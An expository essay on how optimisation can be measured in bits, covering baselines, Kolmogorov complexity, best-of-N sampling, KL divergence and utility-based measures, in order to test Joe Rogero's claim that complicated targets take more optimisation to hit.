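# How much optimisation it takes to hit a target, and whether simple targets are easier

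## Targets, baselines and description length

Optimisation, in the broad sense, is any process that pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Natural selection optimises organisms, an engineer optimises engines, and a chess program optimises when it looks for a winning move. Some outcomes take more optimisation than others. One explanation is that a specific complicated thing takes more optimisation to produce than a specific simple one.

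Joe Rogero made this claim on 3 October 2025, in the first argument of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of blog posts on why he expects AI research on its current path to end in disaster. (Rogero also writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) He uses the claim to argue that it is harder to make a machine good than to make it smart. He measures a thing's complexity by the length of its shortest possible description, and thinks more complex things are probably harder to find or build, though he offers no proof. If the claim holds, it matters well outside AI, because it doesn't depend on what the complex thing is or who is looking for it.

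A target can be hard to hit in several senses. Very few outcomes may count as hitting it, it may take many words to specify, or finding it may take a long search. The search can be long even when one short sentence specifies the target, as with the prime factors of a large number.

### The target and the baseline

A lock has twenty switches, each either up or down. If 1 stands for up and 0 for down, each setting is a string of twenty bits, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such strings. These strings make up the *outcome space*, the set of all outcomes under consideration. The *target* is the set of outcomes that count as success, which here contains only the one string that opens the lock.

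Someone who flips a fair coin for each switch will open the lock with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Such odds are convenient to count in bits. Each bit halves the outcome space, and twenty halvings leave a single string, so the lock is a 20-bit target. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same measure in *Optimization* (2008), where he wrote that an optimiser with 20 bits of power can hit a target of one in a million. A process's *optimisation power* is the combined probability of every outcome at least as good as the one it reached, converted into bits.

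A target may hold more than one outcome, and the larger the target, the fewer bits it takes to hit. Suppose the last four switches have come loose and no longer matter. Sixteen strings now open the lock, so the odds improve to 1 in 65,536 and the figure drops to 16 bits.

So far we have assumed fair coins. The coins supply the *baseline distribution*, the probabilities outcomes would have if nothing were optimising, and a different baseline gives a different number of bits for the same lock. Suppose a weak spring under each switch leaves it down three times out of four. A lock that opens when every switch is down is then an 8.3-bit target, because (3/4)²⁰ is about 1 in 315. A lock that opens when every switch is up is a 40-bit target, with odds of about one in a trillion.

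The right baseline depends on more than the lock itself. Yudkowsky's companion post *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, calls for "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can represent our beliefs about what would happen if we did nothing or took some default action.

The choice of outcome space matters just as much. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. A car of any kind is an extremely small target among all the ways to arrange the Corolla's 10²⁹ or so atoms. If the possible outcomes are instead the ways to reshuffle the parts of its air conditioner, a car that drives is an easy target, because nearly every reshuffle leaves the car drivable, but a car with working air conditioning is still a hard one. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people also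 tend to introduce a baseline of their own. A solution that is obvious to a human seems probable, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

### Description length

The *description length* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and most of the literature calls it Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a run of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. To print a run of another length, only the number of repetitions would have to change, and the number 10,000 takes 14 bits.

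Suppose you toss a coin 10,000 times and record the results as a string. A program can always quote the string in full, which takes 10,000 bits plus a small overhead, mostly to mark where the string ends. There is almost certainly no much shorter program that prints it, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 9,980 bits, and each prints at most one string, while the tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results. The chance of getting a string with a program that short is therefore below 1 in 2²⁰, which is lower than the chance of opening the twenty-switch lock with one blind guess.

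A string can look random and still have a short description. The binary digits of π look like the results of coin tosses, but a short program can print any number of them. K(x) also doesn't depend on running time, so the shortest program for a string may be a few lines long and take a century to run.

Switching between two programming languages changes a string's description length by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. For example, adding a Java compiler written in LISP to the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program for x, longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler. The same method works in the other direction. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) states the rule for universal machines in general, where the constant comes from the extra program length needed to simulate one machine on the other.

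That is good enough for long strings. It is of little use for short ones, because a compiler can be far longer than the string itself. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints the code of the twenty-switch lock, and the code would then have a one-symbol description, however patternless it looked. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful", but the theory can describe how description length grows as strings get longer. Comparing simple codes with complicated ones therefore requires a bigger lock, such as one with 10,000 switches.

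A worse limitation is that no program can compute the description length of an arbitrary string. Vitányi (2020) explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that we can't simply run every program up to roughly the length of the string and keep the shortest one that prints it, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify which ones.

Cleverer methods can't compute K either. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer program could take a number m, go through the strings one by one, and print the first whose description length is at least m. Suppose this longer program is 1,000 bits long and m is 2,000. Specifying m adds at most about 22 bits, so about 1,022 bits would be enough to print a string whose shortest program is at least 2,000 bits long. That is impossible, so no program computes K. Vitányi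 proves a stronger result for a close variant of K, that any program that gives answers for infinitely many strings gets at least one of them wrong.

One can find an upper bound on the length of the shortest description by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer. The shortest program found so far that outputs the target can only get shorter, though in general nobody can tell when it has reached the minimum. In practice people use a compressor such as gzip. A file that gzip shrinks a great deal has a short description, but a file that it cannot shrink may have one too, as the digits of π do.

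A description can also use information that is already available. The *conditional description length* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If x is a lock's code and y is a card with the code written on it, K(x|y) is tiny for any code.

### Search effort

*Search effort* is the number of candidates or computing steps a given searcher needs to reach the target. On the lock with twenty switches, someone who tries the settings in random order, without repeats, needs about 524,000 tries on average. Someone who keeps no record and flips twenty coins for each try needs twice as many. Someone who counts up in binary from all switches down opens an all-down lock on the first try and an all-up lock on the 1,048,576th. Yet both locks are 20-bit targets with fair coins as the baseline, and "all down" is about as easy to describe as "all up".

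Feedback can change the effort much more, even when the outcome space and the target stay the same. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) considered a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, one can set the dials one at a time, and the average drops to five hundred. With a similar fault, the twenty-switch lock could be opened in twenty flips.

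Estimating effort from the size of the target alone has misled people. Simon discusses H. Jacobson's estimate of how long evolution would need to produce complex systems. Jacobson assumed that the expected time to reach a state is inversely proportional to the state's probability, so each extra bit doubles the expected time. His totals were so large that evolution looked rather improbable. Simon did a similar calculation but allowed for stable intermediate forms, and got far smaller totals.

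Yudkowsky deliberately left effort out of his measure of optimisation power. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that climbing a single hill seems a lesser feat than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random guess is equally unlikely to land on either summit. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that one kind of search might stall where another would succeed immediately. In *Optimization* he proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. A commenter there pointed out that without the division, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

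This matters for the claim because Rogero states it in terms of optimisation *pressure*, which could mean either power or effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* says that power is observed from outside, regardless of how the search works, while effort, "which we sometimes call pressure", depends heavily on the choice of searcher. Rogero describes pressure as work, which fits that reading. But *Against Muddling Through* lists the argument under the heading "Good is a smaller target than smart", and a target's size depends on the target and the baseline, not the searcher. Neither power nor effort is defined in terms of description length.

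Both theories use bits, which makes them easy to confuse. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare K with Claude Shannon's measure of information, which depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages. A source that can send only two messages carries at most 1 bit per message by Shannon's measure, but the shortest programs for both messages can be arbitrarily long. For example, a machine with a single switch might print one encyclopaedia when the switch is up and a different one when it is down. If the baseline is a fair coin, getting the encyclopaedia one wants is a 1-bit target, even though the description of that encyclopaedia may run to many millions of bits.

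Suppose one code for the lock with 10,000 switches has every switch up and another came from coin tosses. With fair coins as the baseline, each code is a single string among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so each is a 10,000-bit target, but their shortest descriptions almost certainly differ by thousands of bits. If the all-up code takes less optimisation, the reason must be a baseline that favours it or a searcher that gets to it sooner, because the count of strings is the same for both codes. When does the length of the shortest description determine how small a target is, or how much effort a searcher must spend to hit it?

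## Measures of how strongly an outcome was optimised

A lock either opens or stays shut, but most things people try to achieve come in degrees. A bridge can be better than nearly every other bridge one could build at the price and still not be the best. Yudkowsky's measure can handle such cases, because it takes the result itself as the edge of the target. If P is the baseline distribution, the optimisation power of reaching outcome x is

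OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcomes at least as good as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, which counts as 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome scores 3 bits, and the worst scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

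Bits from unrelated projects add, because the chance of doing at least as well on both is the product of the two chances. A 2-bit result in the garden and a 10-bit result at the office total 12 bits.

### Luck and the best of many draws

A process with no skill still gets a positive score on average. Picking one of the eight outcomes at random scores an average of 1.09 bits. If there are so many outcomes that ties never happen, the average is 1.44 bits. In that case, half of all draws score less than 1 bit, a quarter score between 1 and 2, and an eighth score between 2 and 3, while rare draws with very high scores raise the average.

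The crudest way to do better is *best-of-N sampling*: make N random draws from the baseline and keep the best one. Its average score, again without ties, is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ ln 2 bits.

The sum comes from a standard fact about waiting times. Let r be the share of the baseline that is at least as good as a given draw. For a random draw, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln r has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one year on average and whose risk of failing does not change with age. The best of N draws corresponds to the last of N bulbs to fail. The first failure comes after 1/N of a year on average, the next comes 1/(N − 1) of a year later, and so on, so the last bulb fails after an average of 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1 years. Dividing this sum by ln 2 converts it into bits.

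For N = 1,000 the sum is 7.49, or 10.8 bits. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit, so going from a thousand draws to a million adds only about ten.

Developers of language models use best-of-N sampling to improve answers. They draw several answers from a model, score each with another program, and return the highest-scoring one. The bits of optimisation then measure progress only by that score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that how well the method works depends critically on the quality of the scoring program.

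How strongly an outcome suggests an optimiser depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimiser as well as without one, and OP(x) covers only the case without. Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser because it would be so surprising without one. A random draw, for example, has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits or more. A commenter rightly compared this reasoning to a common misuse of p-values. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence *against* an optimiser, however rare it is by chance.

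A single outcome is weak evidence about the process that produced it, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rates an action by its expected optimisation power, averaged over all the outcomes it might lead to.

### The least change that guarantees the target

There is another way to arrive at bits, which starts from the whole distribution of outcomes. An optimiser replaces the baseline distribution P with some new distribution Q. The *relative entropy* or *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far Q has moved from P:

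D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)].

It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. How large must it be for Q to hit a target T every time?

Let P_T be the baseline restricted to the target, so that P_T(x) = P(x)/P(T) for each outcome in T. Since Q never leaves T, we can replace P(x) in the formula by P(T) × P_T(x), which gives

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_T) − log₂ P(T).

The term D(Q‖P_T) can't be negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P_T. So the smallest change that guarantees the target is −log₂ P(T) bits, which is Yudkowsky's figure. The Q that achieves this minimum gives zero probability to everything outside the target and keeps the relative odds of the outcomes inside it the same.

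The twenty-switch lock with four loose switches is a 16-bit target. Setting the sixteen working switches correctly and leaving the loose ones to chance is a 16-bit change. Also requiring the loose switches to be up makes it a 20-bit change, but the extra 4 bits don't help open the lock.

Best-of-N sampling guarantees very little, and here the two ways of counting come apart. The best of 1,000 draws falls in the top thousandth of the baseline only 63 per cent of the time. To find its KL divergence, let u be the share of the baseline that is worse than the chosen outcome. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the baseline probability of an outcome at u by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The average of ln u over the chosen outcomes is −1/N, so the average logarithm of that multiplier is

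ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula's result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. For a single draw it gives zero, which seems right for a process that has changed nothing.

| Draws | Average optimisation power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Chance of beating one fresh random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 50% |
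| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 18.5 | 99.9999% |

These figures again assume that ties never happen. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) proves that the KL formula, which researchers on language models have often treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. The true value can be far lower. For example, if the draws are tosses of a fair coin and heads is the better outcome, the best of many tosses is almost certainly heads. The KL divergence is then at most 1 bit no matter how many tosses there are, while the formula grows without limit.

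*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-N sampling with a family of other ways to shift a model's answers and finds it essentially optimal, in that almost none of them beats the original model more often at the same KL divergence. But best-of-N can still need many samples, as it can take a thousand draws to move the distribution by 8.5 bits.

### Bits from a utility function

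A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes and someone gets the second-best. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, this seems more of an achievement if the second-best is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits in both cases. A *utility function* includes the missing information, because it assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

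John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) describes an exact link between utilities and bits. The link relies on the kind of code Shannon studied, which saves space by giving common messages short codewords, as Morse code does by giving the letter e a single dot. If a model assigns outcome x the probability m(x), the best code for that model uses −log₂ m(x) bits for x.

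If the model is chosen so that m(x) is proportional to 2 to the power u(x), where u is the utility function, better outcomes get higher probabilities and therefore shorter codewords. The codeword for x is a constant minus u(x) bits long, so maximising expected utility also minimises the expected length of the codeword. For example, if there are two outcomes with utilities 0 and 3, their probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9, and their codewords take 3.17 and 0.17 bits, ignoring the need to round. Getting the better outcome instead of the worse one saves exactly 3 bits.

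"Description length" here means length under a code derived from the preferences, not the length of the shortest program, K(x), so the result doesn't prove that optimising the world means making it simpler, as the title might suggest. One of Wentworth's readers wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, although every extra hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth replied that the code for this goal should give smooth walls very long codewords. Walls full of holes would also need long codewords, because there are so many ways to arrange the holes, but those for smooth walls could be longer still. Under that code, the wall full of holes has the shorter description, even though a short program can describe the smooth wall.

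Wentworth's bits are also a poor measure of how much optimisation took place. A utility function represents someone's choices between gambles, and those choices stay the same if we multiply every utility by ten. Utilities of 0 and 3 then become 0 and 30, and the good outcome saves 30 bits instead of 3. Wentworth noted that the scale can be chosen freely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that his extra bits are extra units of utility, so his link between utility and bits doesn't provide an independent measure.

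Other attempts had similar problems. In 2012 Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimisation, tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current value. Multiplying all utilities by ten no longer changes the result, but adding a constant does, even though neither affects any choices. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 is a gain of 100 per cent, but if 99 is added to every utility, the same rise goes from 100 to 101, a gain of 1 per cent.

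*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix the zero point by measuring utility from the worst outcome upwards. The score then depends on the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores −log₂(4/7) ≈ 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits. The post rejects the measure because it is this sensitive to the worst outcome. The measure also doesn't serve its original purpose, because the second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0 bits whatever its utility. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the top two supply all of it.

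### Conditions no interesting measure seems to meet

Later in 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure that compares an action with the baseline. They had six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the measure.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
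- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged gets zero.
- Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility gets the higher figure.
- A random mixture of two actions gets the corresponding average of their figures, so a fair coin toss between them gets the midpoint.

They added an informal seventh, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird".

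They then proved that only expected utility, shifted and rescaled, meets all six formal conditions. The condition on mixtures requires the measure to be an average of scores assigned to outcomes. The condition on higher expected utility requires these scores to rank all gambles exactly as the utility function does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in zero point and unit. Assigning zero to unchanged expected utility fixes the zero point, leaving only the unit to choose.

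One could, for example, pick a good outcome and a bad one, call the gap in utility between them one unit, and count how many units an action adds to the baseline's expected utility. That is a sensible way to report a gain, but it has nothing to do with information theory. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that the unit might depend on the baseline and the utilities in some subtle way that makes the result interesting, so they regard their theorem as moderately strong evidence rather than a reason to end the search.

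Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions. It can jump when a utility changes slightly, it can be positive when expected utility hasn't moved, and it can score the worse of two actions higher. In the earlier example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and an optimisation power of 0.58 bits. An action that gets the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome the other half has an expected utility of 2, but its average optimisation power is 0.79 bits.

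Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. One reader asked MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel why optimisation should follow expected utility at all. Someone who wants money may earn less by robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it than by taking a menial job, but that doesn't make the robbery easier. They found this view very reasonable, though one might also want to credit only *useful* optimisation. Rogero's claim is about how hard outcomes are to reach, and for that purpose the reader's view is the stronger one.

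Altair has gone back to using rankings. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that only an agent choosing between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Natural selection works without that information, since mutations arise and some of the mutants die. His later measure is Yudkowsky's figure for the state a system ends in minus the figure for the state it started in. If we rank three coins by the number of heads, one head scores 0.19 bits and three heads score 3 bits, so going from one head to three gains 2.81 bits.

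The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested keeping utilities and giving up the condition on mixtures. He treats KL divergence as a measure of disturbance that does not depend on goals. The optimisation in an action is the least disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. If an action disturbs the world greatly for a small gain, only the disturbance required for that gain counts. If expected utility falls, the measure is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would restore the loss.

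For a target that one either hits or misses, this resembles the least-change calculation above, but KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the order of the two distributions matters a great deal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write Garrabrant's measure with the baseline first. In that order, opening the twenty-switch lock 99 per cent of the time scores 6.6 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-hundred target 99 per cent of the time scores 6.5 bits. Certain success has an infinite score in both cases. This version therefore measures reliability and barely depends on how small the target was. With the new distribution first, the figures become 19.7 and 6.5 bits, and certain success scores 20 and 6.6 bits, in agreement with Yudkowsky.

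### Where the baseline comes from

Yudkowsky's measure and those based on KL divergence all need a baseline, and readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether there is a right one. One commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If we count possible worlds, pressing the first takes far more optimisation power than pressing the second, even though each takes a single push.

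Counting all worlds equally also hides how much easier it is to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert. The obvious fix is a baseline that gives tacos a higher probability in Berkeley. If the chance of getting one without special effort is one in two in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, then getting one counts as 1 bit of optimisation in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. The commenter saw two problems with this. First, probabilities describe what somebody believes, whereas the difficulty of finding a taco in a desert seems to be a fact about deserts. Second, assigning the probabilities requires already knowing what makes a taco easy or hard to get, which the measure was supposed to explain.

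Another commenter objected that if you know exactly how an optimiser works, its success doesn't surprise you, so it seems that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Altair replied that the measure is how surprised you would be if you believed that no optimiser was present, whether or not you believe it. In his view, optimisation is a system's movement up a ranking, and Yudkowsky's bits measure how much of it occurred, just as length measures how big an object is without defining what an object is.

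This answers the worry about the all-knowing observer, but it doesn't explain how to construct the baseline. Yudkowsky once described a friend driving him to an airport through an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict any of the turns but can predict that he will arrive. If the baseline contains everything he believes, it already makes his arrival likely, so the friend counts as having done no optimising. To measure the friend's optimisation, he has to remove the friend's purpose from the baseline while keeping the roads, the car and the random turns. People do this easily in familiar cases, but nobody in the discussion had a general procedure for it.

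A figure in bits means little without a stated baseline. If two people disagree about a target's baseline probability by a factor of a thousand, their figures differ by about 10 bits, which hardly matters if the target measures thousands of bits. But other disagreements grow with the size of the outcome. If each switch of the 10,000-switch lock had the weak spring from the twenty-switch lock, a switch left alone would be down three times out of four. The all-down code would then fall from 10,000 bits to about 4,150, and the all-up code would rise to 20,000.

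One commenter hoped to remove the subjectivity by using Kolmogorov complexity, arguing that an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water no matter who is looking. But if the baseline favours short descriptions, complicated outcomes require more optimisation by definition. Rogero's claim would then be true because of the measure chosen, and we would still need a reason to think that simpler outcomes are more likely than complicated ones when nobody is optimising.

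### Power against effort

Even with an agreed baseline, bits of optimisation power don't measure how the result came about. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the formula ignores both the number of trials and how many of them must happen one after another, and depends on little except the size of the space of possibilities.

The dispute continued in *How to measure optimisation power*, where a critic raised the familiar objection that exhaustive search gets the maximum score. The defender replied that time limits are part of how the outcome is defined. If somebody will smash an AI after a year unless it has produced something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it scores zero. The critic correctly answered that the same search would then get different scores if given ten minutes or ten years. The defender accepted that the score therefore applies to a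 whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone.

Wentworth had a similar argument with a reader called localdeity about how far an outcome narrows down the possible states of the world. Typing a hundred chosen digits picks out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits. Raising one's net worth to exactly a trillion dollars, out of all whole-dollar amounts from zero to a trillion, picks out one in 10¹², or 40 bits. Typing the digits is far easier, even though it is more bits. In a cleaner example from localdeity, one person wants to put ten heavy rocks in the bottom row of a wall of cubbyholes, which has ten rows of ten, and another person wants them in the top row. Each target is one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting.

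Wentworth replied that energy is limited and useful for many things, so the comparison should include what else the lifter could have done with it. The top row takes more energy, which leaves less for other goals. This explains why people mind the extra lifting, but it also means that the 44 bits don't capture the difference between the rows, which is entirely in a resource that the count of arrangements leaves out. localdeity added that even counting the energy may not help. A charged battery has few possible states and the waste heat from using it has many, so an action that uses a lot of energy can leave the world in a wider range of states than doing nothing.

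Yudkowsky himself left the measure of optimisation power unchanged and accounted for resources only when measuring intelligence. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) suggests dividing optimisation power by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system, as an alternative to dividing by resources. This prior optimisation matters for a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. As *Measuring Optimization Power* notes, the programmers did their work once, while the machine had to optimise every game afresh. "Cross-domain" adds that an intelligent system should be able to optimise in many different fields.

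Other definitions of intelligence also include resources. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, quotes one from the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Their definition covers both power, through the size of the search space, and effort, through the speed of the search.

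Dividing bits by the number of tries gives odd results, however. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits for one try, while the best of 1,000 draws averages 10.8 bits, or about 0.01 bits per try. By this ratio, a single random guess is the most efficient optimiser. Under KL divergence, a single guess correctly scores zero, but the ratio peaks at five draws and then declines. Both ratios eventually fall because bits grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of tries.

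The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division at the time. He thought one should describe how a system's output varies with each of its inputs, as economists do for a factory. For search, this means comparing how many bits different methods achieve with the same number of tries, or how many tries they need to achieve the same number of bits. On Simon's safe, listening for clicks and guessing blindly both end at the same combination, a 66-bit target, and differ only in the number of tries they take.

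The work needed to hit equally small targets can vary as widely between problems as between methods. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with a famous problem in logic. The subtraction is to find y in x + y = z, given x and z. The logic problem is to find values that make a formula with many yes-or-no variables true. We can arrange the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which makes them equally small targets. A pocket calculator does the subtraction at once, but no known method solves every such formula in a reasonable time. The philosopher Toby Ord had challenged Yudkowsky in 2008 with a pair of problems about strings of bits.

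## Small targets and complicated targets

Ord first asked for a string of 10 million bits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so hitting this target takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power if the baseline is fair coin flips. He then asked for 10 million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. He estimated that millions of times more strings would qualify, so the song is a larger target and takes fewer bits of optimisation power to hit. But a few lines of code can solve the first problem almost instantly, while producing the song looks far harder.

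In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Ord added a cleaner comparison. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ord imagined one so large that its solution fills 100 million bits and only two strings solve it, perhaps because the best route can be driven in either direction. He treated this target as equal in size to the string with matching neighbours, which is correct if the solution fills 10 million bits instead, still enough to put more than half a million cities in order. Both targets then measure 9,999,999 bits, even though a line of code can produce the matching string and finding the route could take a computer years.

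Yudkowsky answered that the first problem seems easy because we invent a short program to solve it so quickly that we don't notice the effort. A mind that couldn't think of the program but could easily sing MP3 files would find the second problem easier. If someone tries strings at random and a tester reports only success or failure, the string with matching neighbours is harder to find than the song. Another commenter objected that the string would again be the easier one to find if the tester graded each attempt.

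Yudkowsky defends the measure by limiting what it covers. He says in the same post that there is "no absolute easiness" of a search space apart from how it responds to random selection. But he also explains that the string seems easy because the program for it comes up early if one goes through all possible programs in order. That explanation depends on description length, which the count of successful strings leaves out.

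### Four kinds of target

A target's size and the length of its description can vary independently. Here are four targets for the lock with 10,000 switches. The baseline is fair coin flips, and the number of switches is treated as known when describing a target.

| Target | Bits needed to hit it | Bits needed to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Any setting with the first switch down | 1 | very few |
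| Every switch down | 10,000 | very few |
| A random half of all settings | 1 | about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| One random setting | 10,000 | about 10,000 |

We make the random half by tossing a coin for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings and letting the lock open for those that come up heads. A description of this target has to record nearly every toss, and there are far more tosses than atoms in the observable universe. With only twenty switches, the record would fit into 131 kilobytes. In either case, a blind guesser opens the lock in two tries on average. The random half is by far the most complicated target in the table, but it is tied with the simplest target as the easiest to hit.

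Adding random alternatives to a target makes it more complicated but easier to hit. If a lock accepts a thousand random 10,000-bit settings instead of one, the description grows from about 10,000 bits to about 10 million, while the optimisation needed falls from 10,000 bits to about 9,990. Long lists of acceptable answers are common and behave in a similar way.

Requirements have the opposite effect. Suppose the first 1,000 switches must match a random pattern and the rest don't matter. The pattern takes about 1,000 bits to describe and 1,000 bits to hit. Extending it to another 1,000 switches raises both figures to 2,000. For targets of this kind, Rogero's claim holds bit for bit, but it fails if the pattern has a short description. Requiring the first 2,000 switches to be down also takes 2,000 bits to hit, yet one short sentence describes it. So a long description suggests a small target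 only if the extra words add conditions rather than exceptions and alternatives.

### The goal and the outcome that meets it

A goal and an outcome that meets it can also differ greatly in description length. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) uses the example of Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library, which holds every possible 410-page book. A short program can generate the whole library by running through all combinations of letters, but almost any single book would take hundreds of pages to specify.

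Someone who wants any book from the library therefore has a simple goal that complicated outcomes can meet. Simple outcomes can meet it too, such as the book containing only the letter a. Similarly, most solutions of sin x = 0 are enormous multiples of π with no short description, but zero is also a solution. A complicated goal, such as the random half of the lock's settings, can also have simple solutions, since there is an even chance that this half includes the setting with every switch down.

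An outcome isn't enough by itself to infer a goal, because any outcome is the best possible one for somebody who wanted exactly that. *Measuring Optimization Power* considers thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted it. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is lets us describe what happens in fewer bits overall. "Somebody wanted this string" fails this test because specifying the goal takes as many bits as specifying the string. For a similar reason, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* assigns a very low prior probability to the idea that a lottery *wanted* its winning numbers to come up.

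Without a restriction of this kind, measuring optimisation power in bits would mean very little, because a goal written after the event can give any outcome the maximum score.

### A limit on how complicated the best outcome can be

Dingle and Hutter prove a bound that uses the same two ingredients, a goal and how well an outcome meets it. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and an *objective* f, a function that gives each outcome a number to be maximised. A program can then pick out any outcome as follows:

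1. List every outcome in the space X in a fixed order.
2. Compute f for each one.
3. Sort the outcomes from best to worst, keeping ties in their original order.
4. Print the outcome in position r.

The program has to contain descriptions of the space, the objective and the rank r. The instructions for listing and sorting are the same length whatever the problem, so they add only a constant c. If n is the size of the problem, such as the number of switches, and the program gets it as input, then

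K(x|n) ≤ K(X|n) + K(f|n) + K(r|n) + c.

For the best outcome, r is 1, which has a very short description. The space usually has one too, such as "all strings of n bits". The best outcome therefore can't be much more complicated than the objective.

The bound also connects description length with optimisation power. Take all strings of n bits as the space and fair coins as the baseline. An outcome of rank r has an optimisation power of n − log₂ r bits, or less if there are ties, and writing down r takes about log₂ r bits. Substituting this into the bound gives

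K(x|n) ≤ n − OP(x) + K(f|n) + small terms.

If the objective is simple, each bit of optimisation power lowers the maximum length of the outcome's shortest description by about one bit. Suppose the aim is to turn as many of the 10,000 switches up as possible, and someone gets 9,000 up. Only about 2⁴⁶⁸⁴ settings do at least as well, so the result represents about 5,300 bits of optimisation. About 4,700 bits are enough to specify which of these settings it is, so its shortest description can't be much longer than that. Keeping the best of 1,000 random settings achieves only 10.8 bits of optimisation on average, so the shortest description can still be nearly 10,000 bits long.

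This complicates Rogero's claim, which associates complicated outcomes with more optimisation. When the goal is simple and every string is equally likely by default, the outcomes that took the most optimisation power must be simple. An outcome can be both complicated and highly optimised only if the goal is complicated too. For example, opening a lock that accepts only one random 10,000-bit code is a complicated and highly optimised outcome, and the goal must include the code.

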